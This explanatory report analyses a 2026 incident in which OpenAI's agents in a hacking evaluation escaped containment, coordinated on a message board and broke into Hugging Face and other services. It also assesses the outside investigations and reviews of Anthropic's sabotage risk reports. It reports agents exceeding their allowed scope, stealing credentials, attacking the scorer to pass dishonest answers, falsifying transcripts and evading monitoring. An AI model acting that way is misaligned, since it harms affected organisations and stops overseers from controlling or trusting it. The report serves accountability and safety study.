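Hugging Face then published a long post-mortem, which Forlini (2026) dates to 27 July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* but to 29 July in a later article. Its summary, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The company now also identified the commercial models that had refused to help as Anthropic's. One employee pointed out that every destructive command the agent sent to cloud services was simulated, which suggests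 that it was not trying to cause damage.

Hugging Face had to correct this document as well. On 29 July, it clarified that the agents had used a program that a customer had left exposed on Modal, a cloud company's platform, and had not compromised Modal itself. It also revised the campaign's duration. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the recovered campaign at about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems.

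The post-mortem could not cover what had happened inside OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, praised its detail and noted that he was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how the agent had got out. On 28 July, OpenAI published an update of seven bullet points. It identified the software that the agents had exploited and disclosed that they had used four accounts on four other services, without naming the services. It also corrected the description of the main model from a "pre-release model" to an internal prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. The correction mattered commercially because the first wording suggested that a product about to go on sale had led the attack.

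In the same update, OpenAI stated that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. As far as anyone knows, that was accurate, but it covered only the Hugging Face incident. In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July a different model had regained administrator access to the company's own research systems. That model was also internal, but it came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship.

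On 5 August OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from the video. The speakers traced the trouble back to May and described the message board and an outage that the agents had caused in early July. They also volunteered the embarrassing story of how OpenAI had discovered its role in the attack. OpenAI had found some stolen credentials and, on 20 July, asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because somebody had used them in the attack.

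The last two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published 91 pages of their own. Earlier public accounts had counted the agents' actions but not the agents themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never took part. Some of the coverage blurred the difference between the agents launched and those that took part. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Axios described "thousands" of agents collaborating on the board.

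In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's. She noted that it had no code and none of the agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. This criticism of the report is fair, but OpenAI quoted many such messages, along with passages of the agents' reasoning, in a blog post it published the same day.

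### What the agents were after

The accounts differ most on the motive that appears in the agents' written reasoning. In July OpenAI wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, and Forlini, summarizing the post-mortem, also wrote that they were looking for answers there.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a dishonest answer past it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it honestly. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In comments to Axios, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance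 footage that might expose them.

The outsiders' version is worse news about OpenAI's models. If agents only steal answers, a developer can hide the answers better, but if they try to deceive whatever is checking them, they cast doubt on the results of other safety tests, including those in system cards.

OpenAI's statements about why its agents attacked Hugging Face are hard to reconcile. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". In its blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident. Further down the post, after this milder explanation, it acknowledged that most agents already had the correct flag, and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer.

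OpenAI's wish to soften the story could explain this, but haste seems more likely. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), Greenblatt wrote that the outsiders' understanding "shifted greatly" on their last visit. That visit ended on 16 August, ten days before publication, so OpenAI may have kept an explanation it had held since July. OpenAI also reported that models had tried to erase or falsify their outputs to fool the scorer, which it would be unlikely to disclose if it wanted to hide the deception.

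OpenAI and the outsiders also appear to disagree about whether agents altered the raw record. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant a different set of logs. The outsiders could not comment on OpenAI's wording because they had not seen its report before publication.

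### Warnings since May

The facts that reflect worst on OpenAI's management came from OpenAI. Its technical report describes several occasions on which staff could have stopped the agents:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
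- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the server and knocked it out, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it.

OpenAI then blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents got onto the internet again the next day.

Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk omits both the observation in May and the alert of 27 June. METR and Redwood could not have supplied the missing events, because OpenAI had limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own handling of the incident. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's report deserves credit for covering April to late July, since a report limited to METR and Redwood's dates would have left out the first warning.

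The public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and decided. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI describes it as one of the experts hired to help its lawyers.

OpenAI also admitted other facts that could damage its reputation. It reviewed the main model's training and found that cheating had become more common and that training had rewarded some of it. Its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. During the break-in on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own storage. These included credentials for its security tools.

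OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post on 26 August, and accepted more blame in the blog post. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have" done so, which admits a failure rather than just the possibility of a better outcome. But the blog post omits the most telling evidence of that failure, which is the alert of 27 June and the advice to let the run continue.

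Some passages plainly flatter OpenAI. In a section heading of the technical report, OpenAI states that it ran evaluations like ExploitGym "in a secure environment", even though the report is about how agents escaped from that environment. OpenAI also calls the incident an "outlier scenario", but it reports that agents in an unrelated training run had already used other people's leaked credentials to write to Hugging Face on 26 May.

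OpenAI's most reassuring claim is that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the current monitoring includes those improvements, its ability to catch this attack is weak evidence of how it would handle one that nobody had seen before.

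### The missing prompt

Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report does not include the prompt, the written instructions that its researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard templates, which a company can use as they are or adapt. OpenAI did not answer her question about the prompt.

The prompt would help readers judge how far the agents went beyond their instructions. In July OpenAI wrote that the evaluation prompts models to pursue advanced attacks by complex paths. An agent that broke into Hugging Face disobeyed if it was told to attack only one named program, but it arguably did what was asked if it was told to find the flag by any means. OpenAI quoted a passage of reasoning that suggests disobedience, in which the agent noted that its instructions concerned the target and "not external HF". However, this is one agent's paraphrase of its instructions, and OpenAI chose the passage.

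OpenAI's experiments suggest that instructions make a large difference. When it repeated ExploitGym tests with the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) and surrounding software from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI changed both at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of either. Still, a company that presents this result as reassurance has good reason to show readers the instructions that preceded the attack.

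On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported two incidents in which outside evaluators had been testing its models, and it paraphrased the agents' instructions in both cases. For the incident at UK AISI, it explained which networks the prompt put in scope and which systems it excluded. It added that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet, which UK AISI considered a possible cause. For the incident at the security firm Irregular, it reported that the agents had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. OpenAI could have published a similar paraphrase for the Hugging Face incident without helping attackers.

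### When companies knew and when they told

Other developers also reported break-ins. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, going back to April. Meta made its own disclosure in August. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident from May. On 10 September OpenAI told the Australian government that its agents had also gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

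The table compares the timing. Dashes mark points that remain unconfirmed.

| Event | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When it told the public | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents take over its package server, 26 June to 4 July | 5 July, after an alert on 27 June | 6 July (the software's maker, about the flaw) | 5 August | The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack |
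| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, 9 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face's disclosure and its replies to OpenAI |
| OpenAI: model attacks a real website in Irregular's test | 29 July | — | 4 August | Notice from Irregular |
| OpenAI: model exceeds its bounds in UK AISI's test, begun 25 July | 3 August | — | 4 August | Notice from UK AISI |
| OpenAI: access to Medicare portal, June | — | 10 September | — | — |
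| Anthropic: three breaches, from April | — | — | 30 July | — |
| Meta | — | — | August | — |
| Google: event in May | — | — | September | A press report |

OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in and called in law enforcement, and it held logs containing the address of an OpenAI server. Silence would have been very risky, so OpenAI's speed is weak evidence that it is generally candid. The delay was also much longer, eight weeks, if it is counted from about 26 May, when staff first saw agents reaching the internet.

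Late detection accounts for much of that gap. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Unless this was a pretence, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Late detection also explains the silence after 27 June reasonably well. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. This explanation is unflattering because it means OpenAI could not see what its agents were doing, so a company concerned only with its image might have preferred a different one.

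An organisation with no product to protect can also take time to disclose a problem. UK AISI sells no models, though it too had something to be embarrassed about. It found the problem in its own test on 28 July, contained it within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August. Six days is not long for an investigation, and it is a useful benchmark for how quickly the companies disclosed their own incidents.

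Legal advice probably shaped the wording of OpenAI's report. Outside lawyers took part in the response, and a lawyer would prefer "could have" to "should have" in any document that a court might read. The same caution might explain why the prompt is missing, since the instructions are relevant to who was responsible for the attack. It does not explain the account of the motive well, because breaking into a company to study a scorer is no more lawful than doing so to steal answers. Legal and reputational caution are hard to separate, as both discourage a company from admitting fault. But the blog post does say "should have", which suggests that neither fully determined what OpenAI published.

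Security was a good reason to withhold some technical details, at least until the software's makers had fixed the flaws. It may also justify leaving one of the other services unnamed, as OpenAI did in both July and August. But it doesn't explain why the public did not learn until 26 August that staff had seen warning signs in May. That information would not have helped an attacker, and OpenAI could have included it in its talk three weeks earlier. OpenAI may have delayed to protect its reputation, but it may also still have been establishing the facts, since its investigation was under way throughout August.

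Google's case fits the reputational explanation best, because the company confirmed the event only after journalists had reported it. But Google might have told those affected privately and thought the matter too small for a public statement. At least ten weeks passed between the access to the Medicare portal and OpenAI's report to the Australian government. If OpenAI discovered the access in early September, it reported the incident promptly. If it found the access in July, while searching its agents' logs after the Hugging Face attack, it left the government uninformed for weeks while publicly promising to notify the owners of affected services.

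## The METR and Redwood investigation: who chose and vetted the evidence

METR and Redwood Research could contradict OpenAI's account of the agents' motive only because OpenAI had let them read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also decided which transcripts they read, which questions they answered and what they could publish. The investigators described these arrangements in their report's footnotes and appendices, in enough detail to show how OpenAI's choices affected the findings.

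### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began work on its premises that evening. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days.

OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered. It told the investigators that it had started the period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and had ended it on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Wijk and colleagues found support for the end date in the transcripts, but checking the start date was outside their remit. Forlini and the investigators' social media summary both gave the scope as 7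 to 13 July, the week from which almost all the investigators' data came.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the ExploitGym question. It was a fair question, since the test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks had the strongest reason to cheat. It was also convenient for OpenAI, because the answer puts part of the blame on somebody else's test.

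The list left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced their behaviour. In their summary, Wijk and colleagues add that OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own inquiry and its planned remedies were out of scope. An outside finding on any of these could have embarrassed OpenAI, although its training methods are also among its most valuable secrets. OpenAI wrote about several of these subjects itself, but the investigators could not check what it wrote.

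OpenAI's report omits the prompt given to the agents, and METR and Redwood do not reproduce it either. But they write that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. This description partly makes up for the missing prompt and is better evidence of disobedience than the single passage of reasoning that OpenAI chose to quote.

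METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free API credits, which pay for use of a company's models. The investigators used about $400,000 worth. The credits were useful only for the investigation, so they had little value as a bribe, but they made the investigators dependent on OpenAI for the means to do their work. OpenAI first let them process 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, and had raised the limit to 400 million by the last visit. It also had to switch off the filters that stopped its model from analysing material about cyberattacks.

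The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. That is a reasonable precaution with a model that had broken into other companies, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would have behaved under different instructions.

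### How the choice of transcripts affected the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the agents' message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. They received the full contents of the board late on the last day.

OpenAI later explained that it had chosen these 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This is a sensible way for a security team to find culprits, but it produces a poor sample for learning how the agents behaved in general. For example, the proportion of agents in the sample that joined the attack would mostly reflect the search terms. An agent that had organised others without using those terms could be missing.

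During the second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing from the transcripts they had. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, excluding fragments of files, and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of those. Allowing for some missed matches, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts it had selected held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It deserves credit for running this larger test, which exposed the gaps in its own selection.

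Gaps of this size are especially damaging to a study of cooperation. If the 70% were missing at random, the investigators would have had both sides of an exchange between two agents in about 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3). With 90% of the activity, they would have had both sides in 81%.

On 3 August, before their second visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. They offered to go ahead without it if they could say in their report what was missing, and OpenAI accepted because compiling the data would take too long. After the second visit, they wrote in their draft that they might have missed important events, since their transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. On 12 August, OpenAI sent them its 30% estimate and invited them back to study a more complete set of transcripts. It may have wanted to avoid an outside report with such a damaging caveat, in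 which case its concern for its reputation improved the evidence. It may also have needed the nine days since the proposal to collect the transcripts.

The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose them with one simple search for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the address of the main message board. The investigators had proposed a similar method, and they could see what it would include and miss. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped with the new one, they had about 1,300 transcripts.

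| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Signs of intrusion | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Signs of intrusion | How agents reasoned about ethics, and what kinds of message they sent, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Use of the message board, added to the earlier set | How the large joint projects developed and who organised them |

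The word PHASEONE appeared often in the agents' messages, and the investigators had taken it for a stage of some project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to one of the main organisers. They also learned that the agents had altered some of the records. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal essay, that they discovered this on their second-to-last day.

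If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators would presumably have published a report that mentioned neither the organiser nor the tampering. Even if every sentence in it had been true, readers might have concluded that respected outsiders had looked for tampering and found none.

The larger set is also limited, because it contains few if any agents that never used the main board. The great majority of the agents OpenAI launched never used it, so the investigation shows little about how most agents behaved.

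### Testing for missing evidence

The investigators repeated their test on the larger set, again with 100 random messages. This time they found the exact action that produced 93 of them. For another six they identified the likely author but not the action, usually because part of a transcript was missing, and they could not trace the last one. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts included a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

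The sample is small, but it supports this conclusion fairly well. If the authors in the set had written only 90% of the messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 of the 100 sampled messages to them would have been about 0.03%. If they had written 95%, the chance would still have been under 4%.

The test compares the transcripts with the message board, and OpenAI supplied both. It would reveal transcripts that OpenAI had left out by accident, but it could miss a deliberate omission if OpenAI had also removed the matching messages. Removing them cleanly in a few weeks would have been difficult, since other agents' replies would still refer to them, and there is no evidence that OpenAI tried. The test also could not detect conversations outside the message board. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' illicit communication through the package server. The investigators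 found this estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully.

For some facts that they could not check themselves, the investigators relied on OpenAI's attestation, a company's formal statement that something is true. The most important of these facts was that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but careful deletions might not leave any. They also had to accept OpenAI's statement that it had never intended to release the internal model.

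In one case, the investigators estimated missing data themselves instead of relying on OpenAI. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, and OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct this. Agents often looked up the time while working, so the investigators used those moments to estimate when everything else had happened. To test the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. The median error over about 139,000 attempts was 12 seconds, although estimates could be hours off in stretches where agents rarely checked the clock. OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were correct to within a few minutes.

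OpenAI kept the raw record, which made it hard to settle questions that arose during writing. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that agreed to risk its own task for the others, but admit they do not know whether it went through with the experiment. They added the story after leaving the premises, and the notes they took with them did not make the outcome clear.

### Reading the evidence with OpenAI's model

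The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days. Semafor, a news site, compared the amount of text to about 10,000 novels. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They then read selected passages themselves. The agents had picked out most of these passages, from transcripts that OpenAI had chosen.

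The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors, some only after a while, and expect that others remain.

More troubling, the model tended to be biased toward the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first had exaggerated, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

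GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues say they did not catch it lying to them but cannot rule out that it did. A model from another company would have been a better choice in this respect, but OpenAI would have had to either send its transcripts to a competitor or install an open model on its own systems.

This affects some findings more than others. The finding most reassuring to OpenAI is that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, as opposed to automated checks. That finding depends heavily on searches by a model that tended to excuse the agents. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but they are not an independent source. The model's leniency is unlikely to explain the finding that the agents wanted to fool the scorer, because a lenient reader would have overlooked such plans. The investigators also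 quote the agents' own words about these plans.

The investigators did not have time to go through all of the model's analysis. The model ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, and the investigators write that they could not read and use much of the results from three of them. One of the three was for attempts to evade security monitoring, so for that subject they used examples from the smaller, less representative set instead.

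### What OpenAI could remove

Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. Between 1 and 21 August, the investigators submitted six versions of their report, and OpenAI returned four rounds of comments or redactions. OpenAI also drew on their work for its own report, so it could adapt its account to theirs, but they had no chance to respond to its account.

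The published report opens with a redaction statement, which tells the public whether the material OpenAI removed mattered to the investigators' conclusions. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where they note it in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This safeguard is useful because if OpenAI deleted an important fact, the investigators could tell readers that something was missing.

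The exception in the statement leaves open whether the redactions noted in the text were important. OpenAI removed details about the sudden resets of the agents' computing environments, which the investigators say were not needed to understand the incident. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and the investigators give no such assurance about that. They warn that they may have rounded the figures in a chart of the resets, in a way they are deliberately not describing. OpenAI said it made most of these redactions to protect intellectual property. That reason is credible for training methods, but outsiders can't check it.

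OpenAI also limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, again to protect intellectual property. The private version of the report had more than 100. The investigators chose the 30 themselves, paraphrased others, and marked the paraphrases as such. The limit is most harmful where the agents' meaning is uncertain, because paraphrasing requires choosing one interpretation. Wijk and colleagues left out one passage because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

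A redaction statement does not cover changes in wording. The investigators say they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of these edits no doubt corrected errors. But the redaction statement would still be true if the most alarming finding had moved from the first page to the sixtieth. Without the earlier drafts, readers can't tell how much OpenAI's comments softened the text, if at all.

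In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that they were also under pressure. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. The investigators write that they were "consciously aware" of this and that it affected judgment calls while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

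This admission is unusually honest, but it is hard to use because the reviewers do not identify the passages it affected. A reader can accept that they believe every conclusion and still wonder which true statements they chose to leave out.

Cotra's essay gives some idea of how the joint report might have read without these constraints. She wrote that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The joint report's opening summary contains nothing like this. OpenAI's comments may be one reason, but the other two investigators may also not share her view, and the agreement excluded the question of whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Still, she published the essay within days, so the agreement evidently did not prevent her from expressing an opinion far more alarming than anything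 OpenAI had written.

### Critics and defenders

Some readers thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They asked why the investigation stopped on 13 July even though the agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems, and why it did not examine how the behaviour had arisen. The best defence is that the investigators published quickly, four weeks after signing the agreement, while OpenAI was still trying to understand the incident. But speed justifies a narrow first inquiry only if a broader one follows.

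Other readers refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could delete material from it and will decide whom to invite next time. Some wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates air crashes. These critics are right that the investigators depended on OpenAI, and the investigators largely concede this in a footnote. But they wrote their own conclusions and took no fee. They also contradicted OpenAI on an important point by giving a more worrying explanation of the agents' motive, which they would be unlikely to do if the review existed only to protect the company's image.

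The report is therefore more trustworthy on some findings than on others. The investigators could establish that many agents wanted to fool the scorer because they had read enough of the agents' reasoning and were free to publish what they found. Showing that something did not happen required complete records and a reliable way to search them, but the investigators had nearly complete records for only one week and relied on OpenAI's model to do the searching.

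The report also gave the public evidence it would not otherwise have had. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's technical report, unlike METR's, contains essentially no verbatim reasoning by its models. OpenAI itself picked the passages in its blog post. The investigators themselves disclosed most of what critics know about the investigation's limits. Outside evaluators have usually said nothing about how developers selected or paid them, so this openness is itself an improvement.

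Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of such incidents. The praise appears in a text that OpenAI had reviewed, but there is a good case for it. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was under no obligation to publish this much detail. OpenAI also voluntarily gave the researchers access, and it supplied better data when they showed that the first set was inadequate.

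The precedent could also do harm. Another developer could now follow OpenAI's terms by choosing the dates, excluding its own conduct and commenting on every draft, and still describe the result as an independent investigation. Whether the investigators should have insisted on better terms depends on what OpenAI would have done if they had refused. It might have agreed, or it might have published its own report alone, with its original account of the motive uncorrected. OpenAI was willing to extend the investigation twice, which suggests that there was some room to negotiate, at least over data.

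### What METR had asked for

METR had set out what it considered a proper investigation on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents, in a May report, in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

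An investigation of this kind would establish what the agents did and why, and then trace the causes. Researchers would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its origins. The agreement with OpenAI covered much of the first part and none of the second. The access differed accordingly:

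| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Nearly complete transcripts for users of one message board over one week, from the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
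| Automated searches of the training data, for instance to see how often similar incidents occurred | None |
| For the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes | None |

METR has an interest in this proposal because it would be an obvious candidate to carry out the investigations. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower inquiries to give the public the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was much like one of these narrower inquiries.

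Some of the access would be expensive. To learn how a set of training data affected a model's behaviour, a developer might have to repeat part of the training without that data, and few companies would volunteer to do that for an outsider. Running the original model should cost much less. But a developer that cuts off access to a dangerous model after an incident would have to let investigators use a copy under tight security, and OpenAI told METR that not even its own researchers could use the model in this case.

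## Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's investigators at OpenAI wrote their own account of what the agents had done. METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is narrower. Anthropic writes an argument about how dangerous its models are, and METR publishes an assessment of it.

The first such pair of documents appeared on 28 October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against the company's intentions. They wrote it as practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks.

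### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic considered nine ways in which its model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models or planting hidden weaknesses in code. It made three claims as evidence against all nine: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks even when told to, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

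According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft with METR on 20 August that included the passages it planned to remove before publication. METR also read a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 fell below one of its thresholds for autonomy.

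METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous capability. Anthropic answered with attestations, which METR could not publish. METR tried to check these answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistency, but this is weak evidence, because if one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one at random would miss the error 90% of the time.

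The most useful correction came from a follow-up question. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, which makes the monitoring less reliable. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer was probably an honest error, since Anthropic found the evidence against it, but nobody could have caught it by reading the report alone.

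METR fully accepted the first of the three claims and "mostly" agreed with the other two. It thought Opus 4 could pursue a simple misaligned aim without writing about it, and might also recognise tests without writing that it had. Anthropic's alignment tests would then be less reassuring than the company suggested. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that sabotaging safety research would be difficult for a model, since that depends on the company's precautions. These objections slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still agreed the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

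Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that could help people misuse models or that was too commercially sensitive. METR found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one. It also persuaded Anthropic to tell readers more about the contents of one important redaction, an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into training Opus 4. The estimate helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability over an earlier model. METR could not directly verify the estimate and had to trust Anthropic that it was right, while readers had to trust METR that the redaction was justified.

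An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published review lists 3 and 9. Some of the published issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more issues than the difference between the two counts. The published review therefore mostly shows the disagreements that remained. If a developer fixed every error before publication, it would appear to have made none.

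Anthropic had the right to check METR's text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. METR understood informally that the check was for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made risk reports a regular duty. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes one every three to six months. Its own experts write the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. Anthropic may redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons it has not listed. It must disclose each redaction and aims to explain it briefly.

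Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body the company created to hold it to its public mission) decides whether a report is significantly redacted.

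GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". Requiring both conditions leaves large gaps. A heavily redacted report on a model that could do half of Anthropic's research would not need an outside review, and neither would a complete but badly argued report on a model that could do all of it. In April, Anthropic (2026) partly filled these gaps by giving the Trust the power to request a review of any risk report.

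Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but since April the Trust has had to approve them. Reviewers need relevant expertise and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They also shouldn't rely "entirely" on further work with Anthropic and similar companies for their income and standing. METR takes no payment but needs access from developers for much of its work, so it meets this standard mainly because of the word "entirely".

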